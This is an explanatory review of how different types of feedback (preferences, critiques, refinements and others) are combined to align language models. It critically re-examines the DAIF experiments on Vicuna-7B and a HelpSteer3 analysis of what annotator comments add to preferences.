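# Combining several types of feedback or using one: what works better for aligning language models, and when

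## Types of feedback and ways of combining them

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text mostly from the internet. This alone does not make its answers truthful or make it follow instructions, so developers train it further on judgements of its output. This further training is called alignment, and the judgements are called feedback. People can pick the better of two answers, score an answer, comment on what is wrong with it, or correct it. Most large training efforts rely mainly on picks between two answers, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed.

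Researchers disagree on whether relying on a single type of feedback is a mistake. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback*, claimed that it gives poor results even when training data are ample, and that each problem should get the type of feedback suited to its difficulty. Others think one well-chosen type is enough, and still others think the benefit of combining types depends on conditions. Part of the disagreement arises because "feedback type" and "combining" can each mean several things.

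### One prompt, seven kinds of feedback

A model might be given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old, in two sentences, why the Moon seems to change shape" and answer, "The Earth's shadow slides across the Moon during the month. When the shadow covers all of it, we get a new Moon." This answer is clear and has the right length, but it is wrong. The Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, while the phases occur because we see more or less of the Moon's sunlit half.

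| Feedback type | Definition | Feedback on the Moon answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A category from a fixed set | "Factually wrong" |
| Rating | A score on a scale | 2 out of 5 |
| Preference | A judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better | Better than a second answer, which blames clouds |
| Critique | A comment in ordinary language on what is wrong or how to improve it | "The Earth's shadow causes eclipses, not phases. Mention the half that the Sun lights." |
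| Refinement | An improved version of the model's own answer, written by the feedback giver | "The Sun lights one half of the Moon. As the Moon circles us during the month, we see more or less of the lit half." |
| Demonstration | An example answer written independently of the model's attempt | "Hold up a ball in a dark room with one lamp and turn slowly on the spot. The bright part you see grows and shrinks, and so does the Moon's." |
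| Automatic check | A program's test of some property | Two sentences: pass |

The label is absolute because it marks the answer as failing on a named property, regardless of how other answers compare. It has no degrees, so a small slip and an invented theory get the same label. Ratings have degrees, and a developer can compare them across prompts, but they are noisy. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a critical review of training on human feedback, reports that annotators often disagree on ratings and that the order in which they see the examples can bias the scores.

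A preference records only the order of the answers. In the table, the model's answer is preferred although both answers are false, and the record does not show by how much or why. Preferences are popular largely because people find them easy to give. They are not obviously more consistent than ratings, though. Chaudhari and colleagues cite a translation study in which annotators agreed with each other no more on preferences than on ratings.

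Only the critique gives a reason. Chaudhari and colleagues illustrate this with a humorous story about two people in a particular profession. If the story is only marked "inappropriate", the lesson could be that humour is wrong, that humour about professions is wrong, or that funny stories should not include real individuals. A one-sentence comment settles which lesson applies. In a summarisation study that they cite, annotators took about three times as long to write a critique as to give a preference, which seems reasonable given how much more detail a critique provides. A person or model still has to act on the critique to produce a better answer.

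A refinement contains the correction, and comparing it with the original shows which words had to change, but not why. A demonstration can introduce an approach the model would not have tried, such as the ball and the lamp, but it does not show what the model got wrong. The automatic check can be repeated many times with almost no effort. In this example, it passes a false answer because the program only counts sentences. Such checks work best where a program can test correctness itself, as with code.

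### How feedback becomes training

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each token of a good answer to a prompt. Developers can use demonstrations and refinements as they are, and can also fine-tune on the winning answer of a preference. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use bad answers, so the model gets no signal about what to avoid. Chaudhari and colleagues list this among the method's main limits.

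A reward model makes use of both. It is a model, usually a language model with a modified last layer, that learns from feedback to give any answer a score. Its usual training material is the comparison pair: two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. To link scores to choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

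P(A is preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 102 and 101 also give 73%. Comparison pairs alone therefore can't determine which score means "acceptable".

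Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the language model against these scores. The model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and another learned component, the value function, estimates the score to expect. Training then makes tokens more probable if they led to a better score than expected, and less probable if they led to a worse one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated updates on the same batch can change a model destructively, so PPO limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of an action (for a language model, a token). With the setting that did best in their tests, an update gains nothing more by moving that probability outside 0.8 to 1.2 times its earlier value. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random controller got 0 and the best result got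 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and the same method averaged −0.39 without it. For language models, developers also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those in its training data.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the model that best trades score against drift. That model gives each answer its old probability times exp(score/β), up to a scaling factor for the prompt, where β is the weight of the drift penalty. Solving for the score gives β times the logarithm of the answer's new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra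 term cancels. A developer can then compute the loss (the quantity that training reduces) from comparison pairs and the probabilities that the old and new models give the answers. Each training step pushes the better answer's probability up and the worse one's down, with more force where the model ranks the pair wrongly. DPO is simpler to run than PPO because the model writes no new answers during training, but in its standard form it accepts only comparison pairs.

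Over-optimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising but the quality it stands for levels off or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found it in DPO-style methods. More comparisons let a developer optimise further before it sets in, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

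### Four meanings of "combining"

One common procedure is to turn every type of feedback into comparison pairs and train on the pool. A preference is already a pair. A refinement makes one, with the corrected answer as winner and the original as loser. Two rated answers to the same prompt also make a pair if their scores differ. For critiques, Yu and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer using the critique and counted the rewrite as the winner. For the Moon answer, the pool would then hold a new text marked as better than the old one, and the sentence about eclipses would be gone. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes that reducing rich feedback to pairs or scores often loses information. The conversion can also add errors, because if the model's rewrite is worse than the original, the pair has the wrong winner even when the critique was right.

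A developer can instead keep each type in its own form and train one model with a separate loss for each. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Safe RLHF. The method's safety model learns from comparison pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and pushes the scores of safe and unsafe answers to opposite sides of zero. This gives the scores a fixed point, which comparison pairs cannot provide. The developer has to decide how much weight each loss gets. Pooling involves the same choice less visibly, because the number of pairs from each type sets its weight.

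Different types of feedback can also be used in sequence. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models this way with 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which were used for supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained on the rankings. Finally, PPO trained the model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts, without any new human judgement. The order matters because most of the ranked answers came from models already trained on the demonstrations.

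The remaining procedure uses a rule to assign each prompt a single type of feedback. Yu and colleagues propose such a rule in Constructive and Diverse Feedback (CDF), renamed Diverse AI Feedback (DAIF) in the 2025 journal version. Easy prompts get critiques, medium ones get refinements and hard ones get preferences, with difficulty measured by perplexity, or how unsure the model is of its own answer. CDF then turns all three types into comparison pairs, so it combines assignment by rule with pooling. Difficulty can also determine how the model is trained, rather than which feedback is used. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) proposes a difficulty-aware way to train on pairs whose two answers are close in quality.

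These procedures differ enough that a result about one may not hold for another. Suppose an experiment pools labels with preferences and finds no gain. The two false answers about the Moon (the shadow and the clouds) are both labelled "factually wrong", so the labels yield no preference pair, and training never uses the fact that both answers are unacceptable. A separate loss for the labels would have used it. The experiment would therefore be weak evidence about the value of labels.

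The benefit of using feedback types in stages may not carry over to pooling them. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that PPO struggles when it starts from a poor model, because a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens and blind exploration rarely finds good text. Demonstrations help by providing a decent starting point. Adding the same demonstrations to a pool of comparison pairs would provide little of that benefit to a model that was already competent. If a rule for choosing feedback types improved results, the variety of feedback alone might explain the improvement. Testing the rule would require comparing it with random assignment of the same types in the same amounts.

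The best single type of feedback may depend on whether a model is trained with PPO or DPO, so a study's finding for one method may not hold for the other. Yu and colleagues trained models on one type of feedback at a time and asked GPT-4 to rate their answers from 1 to 5. Preferences scored slightly higher than critiques under PPO (3.82 against 3.77) but lower under DPO (3.68 against 3.77). The gaps are small and the test had only 300 prompts, so neither ranking is very reliable. Refinements are best left out of this comparison because their GPT-4 scores are identical to the last digit under both methods, overall and on every task, which looks like a copying error.

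### Type, source and disagreement

The type of feedback is the form a judgement takes, such as a ranking or a critique, and its source is whoever or whatever made the judgement. Jiang and colleagues rightly treat the two separately. Contractors made the rankings for InstructGPT, while GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial language model, made all the critiques, refinements and preferences for CDF. A preference from a contractor and one from GPT-3.5-turbo are the same type of feedback from different sources. Some datasets treat the forum answer with more upvotes as the preferred one, although nobody asked the voters to compare the answers.

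The distinction between the form of feedback and its source matters when interpreting experiments. If human critiques work better than a model's preferences, the reason may be their form or the fact that people wrote them, and we can't tell which from the result alone. Automatic checks don't fit neatly into the table above, because a program is strictly a source. Its feedback is a label when it reports pass or fail, and a rating when it reports the share of tests passed. Automatic checks have their own row because their strengths and weaknesses come mostly from the program.

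Comparisons between answers can hide disagreement between people. If half of the annotators prefer answer A and half prefer B, a reward model that fits these choices exactly gives both answers the same score, as it would if everyone had found them equally good and chosen at random. Critiques from both groups would show why they disagree, but a developer would still have to decide whose preferences to follow. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their training fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

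*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* gives a rough estimate of how much annotator disagreement comes from the answers themselves, using HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. A simple statistical model given only the text of the two answers explained 10.4% of the variation in disagreement across the whole dataset, but only 1.5% for answers about code. The rest may come from the prompts, the annotators, or features of the text that such a simple model misses.

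## The case for combining feedback matched to difficulty

In their 2023 preprint, Yu and colleagues wrote that a single type of feedback gives suboptimal performance "even when ample training data is available". In *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) dropped that phrase and wrote instead that a single type can lead to overfitting.

The two claims have different implications. If one type of feedback falls short even with ample data, a developer who already has a million preferences should still gain by collecting another type. Overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its examples, is mostly a problem of scarce data, and more examples usually help. Yu and colleagues use the term loosely to include over-optimisation, and they blame both on the inefficient use of data that comes with a single type. They credit this explanation to "previous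 studies" but cite none for it. The newer claim is easier to defend and fits their experiments better, since they hardly varied the amount of data.

When the authors revised the preprint for journal publication, they kept the rule of giving critiques to easy prompts, refinements to medium ones and preferences to hard ones, but changed its justification. The preprint based the rule on a theory of human learning, and the journal version based it on a calculation of how much a model can learn from each type of feedback. There was also a precedent in robotics, where Bıyık and colleagues had taught machines a reward function from demonstrations and preferences together. In the authors' view, nobody had yet asked which type of feedback suits which training example for a language model.

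### How the method works

Yu and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts at random from each of three public datasets: questions from WebGPT comparisons, conversations from HH-RLHF, and Reddit posts to summarise from OpenAI's TL;DR collection. Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, answered all 30,000 by choosing the most probable token at every step. It could already follow instructions because it had gone through supervised fine-tuning.

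Yu and colleagues then measured the perplexity of each of Vicuna's answers, which is higher when the model gives the answer's tokens lower probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.36, about 0.71, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, about 1.41. If every token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1. Yu and colleagues sorted the prompts by perplexity and split the list into three equal groups. The "hard" prompts are therefore the ones whose answers had the highest perplexity, and a prompt that Vicuna answered wrongly still counts as easy if the answer's tokens had high probabilities.

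The formula in the journal version lacks the minus sign in the exponent. As printed, it gives the average probability instead of its inverse, which would reverse the groups. This looks like a misprint, because everywhere else the authors treat high perplexity as high uncertainty. Still, anyone who repeats the experiment should check the published code.

GPT-3.5-turbo supplied all the feedback. One of the easy prompts is a conversation about the War of 1812 in which the user keeps asking for more. Vicuna replied with two sentences about the Treaty of Ghent. GPT-3.5's critique advised adding the major battles, the reasons for the conflict and the consequences, and Vicuna rewrote its answer accordingly. OpenAssist, an open-source reward model used to score the answers, gave the original −0.27, Vicuna's rewrite 0.68 and GPT-3.5's own improved version 0.52. A second, independent answer scored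 −0.83, and GPT-3.5 also preferred the original when it compared the two. Because this prompt was in the easy group, DAIF kept only the critique, as a pair with Vicuna's rewrite as the winner and its first answer as the loser.

Once every type has become a pair, nothing of the critique's text remains in the training data. DAIF therefore compares three ways of producing a better and a worse answer:

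| Group | Feedback type | Winning answer | Losing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Critique | Vicuna's rewrite, following GPT-3.5's advice | Vicuna's first answer |
| Medium | Refinement | GPT-3.5's rewrite | Vicuna's first answer |
| Hard | Preference | The one of two Vicuna answers that GPT-3.5 preferred | The other Vicuna answer |

For PPO, a reward model was trained on 90% of the pairs, using the version that did best on the remaining 10%. Vicuna then trained against it on another 30,000 prompts. These prompts had no feedback of their own, so difficulty affected PPO only through the reward model. DPO used the pairs directly. Both methods included some ordinary text prediction to counter overfitting.

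To find out whether the combination mattered, they also collected all three types of feedback for all 30,000 prompts and trained five comparison models with each method. Three were each trained on a single type. The fourth, Random, was trained on one randomly chosen type per prompt. The fifth, Full, was trained on all three types for every prompt, which gave it about 90,000 pairs, compared with about 30,000 for every other run, including DAIF.

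### Results against single types and random mixing

The test set had 3,000 new prompts, 1,000 per task. OpenAssist's score was the main measure, and GPT-4 also rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Feedback used in training | OpenAssist score, PPO | OpenAssist score, DPO | GPT-4 rating, PPO | GPT-4 rating, DPO | Reward-model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna-7B) | 0.456 | 0.456 | 3.23 | 3.23 | – |
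| Critiques only | 0.683 | 0.689 | 3.58 | 3.68 | 86.5 |
| Refinements only | 0.708 | 0.694 | 3.62 | 3.60 | 83.2 |
| Preferences only | 0.731 | 0.798 | 3.83 | 3.78 | 73.5 |
| Random | 0.695 | 0.724 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 80.8 |
| Full | 0.662 | 0.671 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 78.0 |
| DAIF | 0.836 | 1.010 | 3.96 | 4.16 | 88.5 |

DAIF scored highest on every measure. With PPO, preferences alone raised Vicuna's OpenAssist score by 0.275, and DAIF raised it by 0.380. With DPO, the gains were 0.342 for preferences alone and 0.554 for DAIF. The differences are sizeable for runs that used the same number of pairs.

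Preferences were the best single type of feedback with both methods. The preprint had listed refinements as the best single type for DPO, but the revised version changed that ranking.

Variety does not seem to help by itself, judging by the Random run in the table. Mixing the feedback types at random scored 0.695 with PPO and 0.724 with DPO, slightly below the averages of the three single-type scores, 0.707 and 0.727. GPT-4's ratings were also close, with Random at 3.69 both times and the single types averaging 3.68 and 3.69. Random mixing was worse than using preferences throughout.

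Full, which covered every type of feedback on every prompt, did worse still. It had three times as many pairs as any other run but scored below each of the single types with both methods. On this evidence, a developer who treated combining feedback as general advice and collected more of every type would pay more and get a weaker model than with a single type.

So the experiment supports the assignment of feedback types to prompts but not variety in itself, although Yu and colleagues present it as evidence for diverse feedback in general. Their tests of other assignments also support this reading, because some that used the same three types in equal shares scored below Random.

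The scores for separate tasks give a stronger argument for DAIF. A developer who trained three models, one per feedback type, and used the best one for each task would average 0.732 with PPO and 0.859 with DPO on OpenAssist's scale. DAIF reached 0.836 and 1.010 with a single model, so combining the feedback types added something that choosing the best of the three models for each task would not have.

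### Which prompts the gain came from

The mix of tasks differed greatly between the three difficulty groups. Vicuna's uncertainty was highest for its summaries, and 9,198 of the 10,000 hard prompts were summarisation prompts. Most conversations were in the easy group and most questions in the medium one.

| Task | Prompts given critiques | Prompts given refinements | Prompts given preferences | DAIF's lead over preferences only, PPO | DAIF's lead over preferences only, DPO |
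|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 12 | 790 | 9,198 | +0.261 | +0.173 |
| Conversations | 6,225 | 3,076 | 693 | −0.003 | +0.244 |
| Questions | 3,763 | 6,128 | 109 | +0.057 | +0.221 |

In the PPO column, summaries account for more than four-fifths of DAIF's total lead. This is odd because DAIF and the preference-only model had almost the same training data for summaries, with 92% of the summarisation prompts getting preferences in both. On conversations, where nearly all the feedback was different, DAIF showed no gain.

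One possible explanation is transfer. The reward model learned from critiques and refinements on the other two tasks, which may have made it a better judge of summaries. The two training runs may also have differed by chance. Each condition has one score, with no repeats and no margin of error, so the results can't separate these explanations. The DPO results fit the theory better, because the biggest gains came on the tasks where the feedback had changed.

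The comparison with Random suggests a simpler explanation, which is that critiques and refinements did little for summaries. With DPO, the score for Vicuna's summaries rose from 0.526 to 0.627 after training on critiques alone and to 0.562 after refinements alone, while preferences raised it to 1.013. The Full run used all of those preferences plus a critique and a refinement for every summary, but scored only 0.582. The refinements seem to have cancelled most of the gain from the preferences.

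DAIF avoided this almost completely by assigning preference feedback to nearly all the summaries, and Random did not. Summaries account for more than half of DAIF's lead over Random with both methods, so a rule such as "don't train on rewritten summaries" would presumably capture a good part of the benefit without measuring difficulty. Assigning feedback types by task alone recovered a little over half of DAIF's lead. That leaves a little under half for perplexity to explain, much less than the headline comparison implies.

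With DPO, the best single type of feedback depended on the task. Both OpenAssist and GPT-4 rated critiques best for conversations, refinements for questions and preferences for summaries, which is close to how DAIF distributed them. With PPO, GPT-4 rated the preference-only model highest of the single-type models on all three tasks. OpenAssist did too, except on questions, where another single-type model scored 0.002 higher. The DPO results therefore support the idea that different tasks need different types of feedback, but the PPO results give it very little support.

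### Refinements from a stronger model

GPT-3.5 wrote the winning answer in every refinement pair, and Vicuna wrote the winning answers in the other pairs. A model trained on refinements therefore learns partly by imitating a stronger model, which could help it even if refinement is not a good type of feedback.

Yu and colleagues added the Random and Full runs to test whether DAIF did well merely because it contained some of GPT-3.5's writing. In Random, as in DAIF, about a third of the prompts had a GPT-3.5 answer as the winner. Random should therefore have done as well as DAIF, but it scored lower. Full contained three times as much of that writing as DAIF and scored far lower, as did the model trained on refinements alone. The amount of text from a stronger model does not explain DAIF's lead.

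The random baseline spread GPT-3.5's answers evenly over the three tasks, about 3,300 for each, while DAIF assigned 6,128 to questions and only 790 to summaries. Training on refinements alone had worked best on questions with DPO (0.930, against 0.806 for critiques and 0.772 for preferences) and worst on summaries, so DAIF largely used GPT-3.5's answers where they were useful. That may be because refinement suits prompts of medium difficulty, which is the DAIF paper's explanation, or because GPT-3.5 was much better than Vicuna at answering questions but not much better at summarising.

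A follow-up experiment could tell these apart by having the same model write all the winning answers. For instance, GPT-3.5 could apply its own critiques, so that critique pairs and refinement pairs would differ only in whether the model wrote out its criticism first. In the original experiment, a stronger model wrote all the refinements, so the results only show the effect of refinement by a stronger model.

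### What the automatic scores measure

The journal version used OpenAssist's scores as its main measure of success and also to calculate how much Vicuna could learn from each type of feedback. It then used that calculation to justify the assignment. A rule that fits OpenAssist's scores on a pilot sample has an advantage when OpenAssist also scores the final results.

Two facts make this less worrying. The authors had already used the same rule in the preprint, with a different justification, so they did not derive it from OpenAssist's scores. GPT-4, which had no part in the calculation, also rated DAIF highest, ahead of preferences by 0.13 points with PPO and 0.38 with DPO on a scale from 1 to 5. The authors acknowledge that automatic judges like these have biases, including one toward longer answers, but they report neither answer lengths nor scores adjusted for length.

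The accuracy of the reward models is weaker evidence than it appears. The test set had 2,700 pairs from 900 new problems, which suggests one critique pair, one refinement pair and one preference pair per problem. DAIF's reward model picked the right winner 88.5% of the time, and the authors conclude that it captures human values more fully than the others. But in the critique and refinement pairs, the winner is always a rewrite of the loser. A reward model that learned to spot rewrites and guessed on the preference pairs would score about 83%. The reward model trained on preferences alone had no rewrites to learn from and scored 73.5%.

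Accuracy on this test also does little to predict how well the trained model performs. Preferences gave the least accurate reward model of all but the best single-type result with PPO, while critiques gave the most accurate single-type reward model but the weakest single-type result.

The Full run's reward model scored 78%, while the critique-only model scored 86.5%, even though Full's model learned from all the same pairs plus the other two kinds, and the test contained all three kinds. More relevant data should not normally make a classifier that much worse, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. If something went wrong in training, Full is poor evidence that giving every prompt all three types of feedback does harm. But Full also did badly with DPO, which needs no reward model, so a fault in the reward model can't fully explain its poor results.

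The most direct evidence about over-optimisation comes from PPO training, during which Yu and colleagues tracked each model's learned reward alongside its OpenAssist score. DAIF's OpenAssist score climbed with the learned reward and then levelled off, while all the other runs over-optimised too early. If "all" includes Random and Full, as the paper's wording implies, then mixing feedback types didn't prevent early over-optimisation unless the types were matched to the prompts. Less over-optimisation may therefore explain part of DAIF's benefit, but Yu and colleagues did this analysis only for PPO, where DAIF's lead was smaller than with DPO.

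### Human judgements

Six researchers in natural language processing compared pairs of answers to 300 of the test prompts. With PPO, DAIF won 33.8% of the comparisons against the model trained on preferences alone, lost 17.9%, and tied the rest. With DPO, it won 51.4% and lost 19.1%.

These gaps are too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. If each prompt counted once, the PPO figures amount to about 101 wins and 54 losses, and a fair coin would produce a split this lopsided less than once in a thousand tries. But the comparison included only one model of each kind, so it can't show whether repeating the training would give the same result.

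The human judgements also lend some credibility to OpenAssist's scores. With PPO, people favoured DAIF most clearly on summaries (46.6% wins to 23.8% losses), less on questions (32.3% to 15.4%) and least on conversations, where 63% of the comparisons were ties. With DPO the order was reversed, and people favoured DAIF most on conversations (55.8% to 11.8%). For both methods, OpenAssist's scores rank the three tasks in the same order as the human judgements. Because people also preferred DAIF's summaries with PPO, the puzzling gain there is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of the scoring.

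However, the judges did not compare DAIF with Random or Full. The human evidence shows that DAIF's answers were better than those of a model trained on preferences. Only automatic scores support the claim that the assignment made the difference, rather than just the use of several types.

The judges also compared DAIF with the reference answers, the ones marked as preferred in the original datasets. DAIF won 73.5% of these comparisons when trained with PPO and 78.2% when trained with DPO. These wins are weak evidence for diverse feedback, although the paper calls them remarkable. Vicuna already outscored the reference answers before any of this training, by 3.23 to 2.79 in GPT-4's ratings and by 0.456 to −0.218 on OpenAssist's scale.

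These figures also have the problem that the average results against the reference answers are identical in the preprint and the journal version for both PPO and DPO, as are the DPO results for each task. But the two versions describe different training data. In the preprint, each preference pair compared an answer from Vicuna-7B with one from the larger Vicuna-13B, while in the journal version both answers came from Vicuna-7B. A third of DAIF's training pairs were preferences, so this change should have altered the model's answers and moved the judges' percentages at least slightly. The results against preference-only training did change from the preprint, where DAIF with PPO had won 29.7% and lost 15.9%.

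The worked examples also leave it unclear which preference pairs were used for which results. The journal version illustrates the method with three prompts, one per difficulty group, and gives a second answer to each for the preference pair. The preprint gives the same three answers with the same OpenAssist scores and attributes them to Vicuna-13B. The authors do not comment on the overlap. The source of the answers matters because a pair that includes a larger model's answer can teach Vicuna-7B something that two of its own answers can't.

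### How far the result extends

All of the results come from one base model, Vicuna-7B, which dates from 2023 and is small and weak by 2026 standards. The article was published in 2025 but submitted in December 2023 and revised in July 2024, so the experiment is older than the publication date suggests.

The model's age matters more because the method depends so heavily on what the model can do. A critique produces a useful pair only if the model can act on it. In the paper's example of a hard prompt, a Reddit post about a girlfriend who has fallen for a close friend, GPT-3.5 told Vicuna to cut redundant information and make the main conflict clearer. Vicuna's rewrite raised the OpenAssist score only from −1.31 to −1.18. A more capable model would probably have made better use of the same critique. Critiques might then work on prompts that were too hard for Vicuna, and the boundaries between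 the groups would shift or disappear.

The theory doesn't require three groups of equal size, so the boundaries were also a choice. The authors varied the shares of the three types with DPO, holding critiques constant in one series and preferences in the other, and found that giving refinements about a third of the prompts was close to the best of the mixes they tried. This supports their choice for Vicuna and these three datasets, but it is very little guidance for a developer setting the boundaries for a different model or different prompts.

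The result is also limited by the source of the feedback. GPT-3.5 did all the work of human annotators, because human annotation is expensive and hard to organise. People may write better critiques than GPT-3.5 did, or vaguer ones, and their preferences may be noisier. Since DAIF depends on the relative usefulness of three types of feedback, a difference in the quality of any one of them could change which assignment is best.

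No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey, cites it to support the claim that no single type of feedback is best across tasks, but did not test the method. That claim is also stronger than the evidence, given how well preferences did on all three tasks with PPO. The survey also lists which form of feedback suits which task and budget as one of the questions that researchers have yet to explore properly. Yu and colleagues have published their code and data, so it would be fairly cheap to repeat the experiment with a current model, several training runs per condition and human judges for the Random comparison.

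## The case that one type of feedback is enough

Yu and colleagues collected critiques, refinements and preferences, but trained their models only on comparison pairs. If every type of feedback is converted into pairs, a developer could skip the critiques and refinements, ask annotators only which of two answers is better, and put the saved effort into collecting more and better comparisons.

Comparisons are easy to make and cheap per judgement. They can be used with a single well-understood loss, Bradley-Terry, so nobody has to decide how to weight several losses. Most other types of feedback can also be converted into pairs, so using only comparisons doesn't exclude other evidence. Yu and colleagues' own results offer some support, since preferences alone outscored both the random mix of types and the run that used every type on every prompt.

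Changing the loss has not clearly helped either. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared published reward models built on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Every version with a modified loss scored lower on average than the original, which was the team's own earlier model. They limit the claim to this family of models.

This plan assumes that a model can learn what it needs from comparison pairs and that annotators need to give only preferences. The evidence for training on pairs is much stronger than the evidence for collecting only preferences.

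### What a comment adds to a preference

Written comments would not be worth collecting if they added little to what a preference already shows. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a preprint, tests this on the HelpSteer3 dataset. More than 6,400 annotators judged the dataset's 40,476 samples (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). Each annotator rated a pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified the choice in one or two sentences. The survey separates each judgment into the sign of the score (which answer was preferred), the full score and the comment.

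It then estimates the mutual information between each part and the majority preference, which is how much knowing the part reduces uncertainty about the preference, measured in bits. If the majority is equally likely to favour either answer, the uncertainty is one bit, so a part that fully reveals the preference provides one bit of information.

The estimate comes from a logistic probe, a simple statistical model that turns a clue into a probability that the majority prefers a given answer. The probe learns from nine tenths of the annotations and predicts the rest, and the process repeats until it has predicted them all. Its average error, called the cross-entropy, estimates how much uncertainty remains:

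information in the sign = uncertainty about the majority − uncertainty left given the sign

information added by the score = uncertainty left given the sign − uncertainty left given the sign and the score

The comment is added last, as 384 numbers that a small language model produces to represent its meaning, and any further drop is attributed to it. The sign alone carried most of the information needed to recover the majority preference, and the score and the comment added only a modest amount.

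The test favours the sign, though, because each annotator's sign is one of the votes that determine the majority preference. If three annotators flipped coins instead of judging the responses, any one of them would still match the majority 75% of the time, so that annotator's sign would carry about 0.19 bits of information about the majority preference.

The dataset's filtering makes this worse. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations per sample that agreed most, and dropped the sample if these differed by more than two points. The remaining annotators can therefore prefer different responses only if all three each rated their preferred response "slightly better" (scores of −1 and 1), and the dataset treats those samples as ties. In every other sample, all three prefer the same response, so the sign of any one score gives the majority preference and a comment adds nothing to it.

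The measured contribution of each clue also depends on the order in which the clues are added. A comment such as "the second answer gets the date wrong" reveals the sign, but the comment gets no credit for that because the sign was added earlier. If the score had been added first, the sign would have contributed nothing, because the score contains it. The analysis does show something useful in practice, that a comment hardly helps with this target once a developer has the preference, but it doesn't show that comments contain little information.

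The survey argues that using the same estimator throughout keeps the ranking fair because any bias pushes every estimate in the same direction, but it may push some further than others. Reducing two sentences to 384 numbers and then passing those to a simple model can lose a lot of information, whereas a single digit enters the probe with no loss.

Comments were much more informative about how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. They carried 0.892 bits about strength beyond what the sign revealed. Shuffling the comments between annotators lowered the estimate to −0.004 bits, which can fall below zero because the probe may predict new cases slightly worse than the base rates would. Three equally common strengths would have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the comments carried a large share of the information about strength.

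This result may partly have simpler explanations. An annotator who has just chosen "slightly better" may repeat those words in the comment, and the survey describes no step to remove them. A score would then give the same information with less effort. The figure is also higher for the whole dataset than for any of its four subsets, which range from 0.716 for code to 0.861 for general prompts. One possible reason is that the multilingual annotators, who worked for a different company, gave mild ratings more often. A comment that reveals its subset would then help the probe predict the strength.

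The survey also checks whether comments relate to what makes the better answer better. It measures whether the difference between an annotator's comments on the two answers runs in the same direction as the difference between the answers themselves. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.070, compared with 0.000 after shuffling. The link is weak but appears in all four subsets, and is strongest for code (0.102).

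The authors conclude that how informative a type of feedback is depends on the objective. Comparisons are enough to find the general direction of people's preferences, but finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning or stating a constraint on style takes richer feedback. They didn't train a language model on these signals, so their analysis covers what an annotation reveals about one pair of answers, not what a model would learn from it about other prompts.

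### Reward models trained on millions of comparisons

If comparisons are enough, reward models should keep improving as developers add more comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) tested this in *WorldPM* with about 15 million pairs of replies from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The two replies in each pair answered the same question and had different net votes, counting the asker's acceptance as an extra vote. They trained reward models of three sizes, using each pair once, and evaluated them on pairs from other sources.

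| Ability tested | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed answers (factual errors, off-topic or incomplete replies) | Kept improving | Kept improving | Kept improving |
| Recognising correct answers (code, maths, knowledge, following instructions) | No improvement | Slight improvement on two tests, decline on some harder ones | Kept improving |
| Agreeing with the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

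For questions with a right answer, the benefit of more comparisons depended on the size of the model. The smallest model showed no benefit on code and maths, so testing it alone would have been misleading. The largest model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the model learning a more general representation of preferences. They report this for a single run, so it is weak evidence that further sudden drops will occur.

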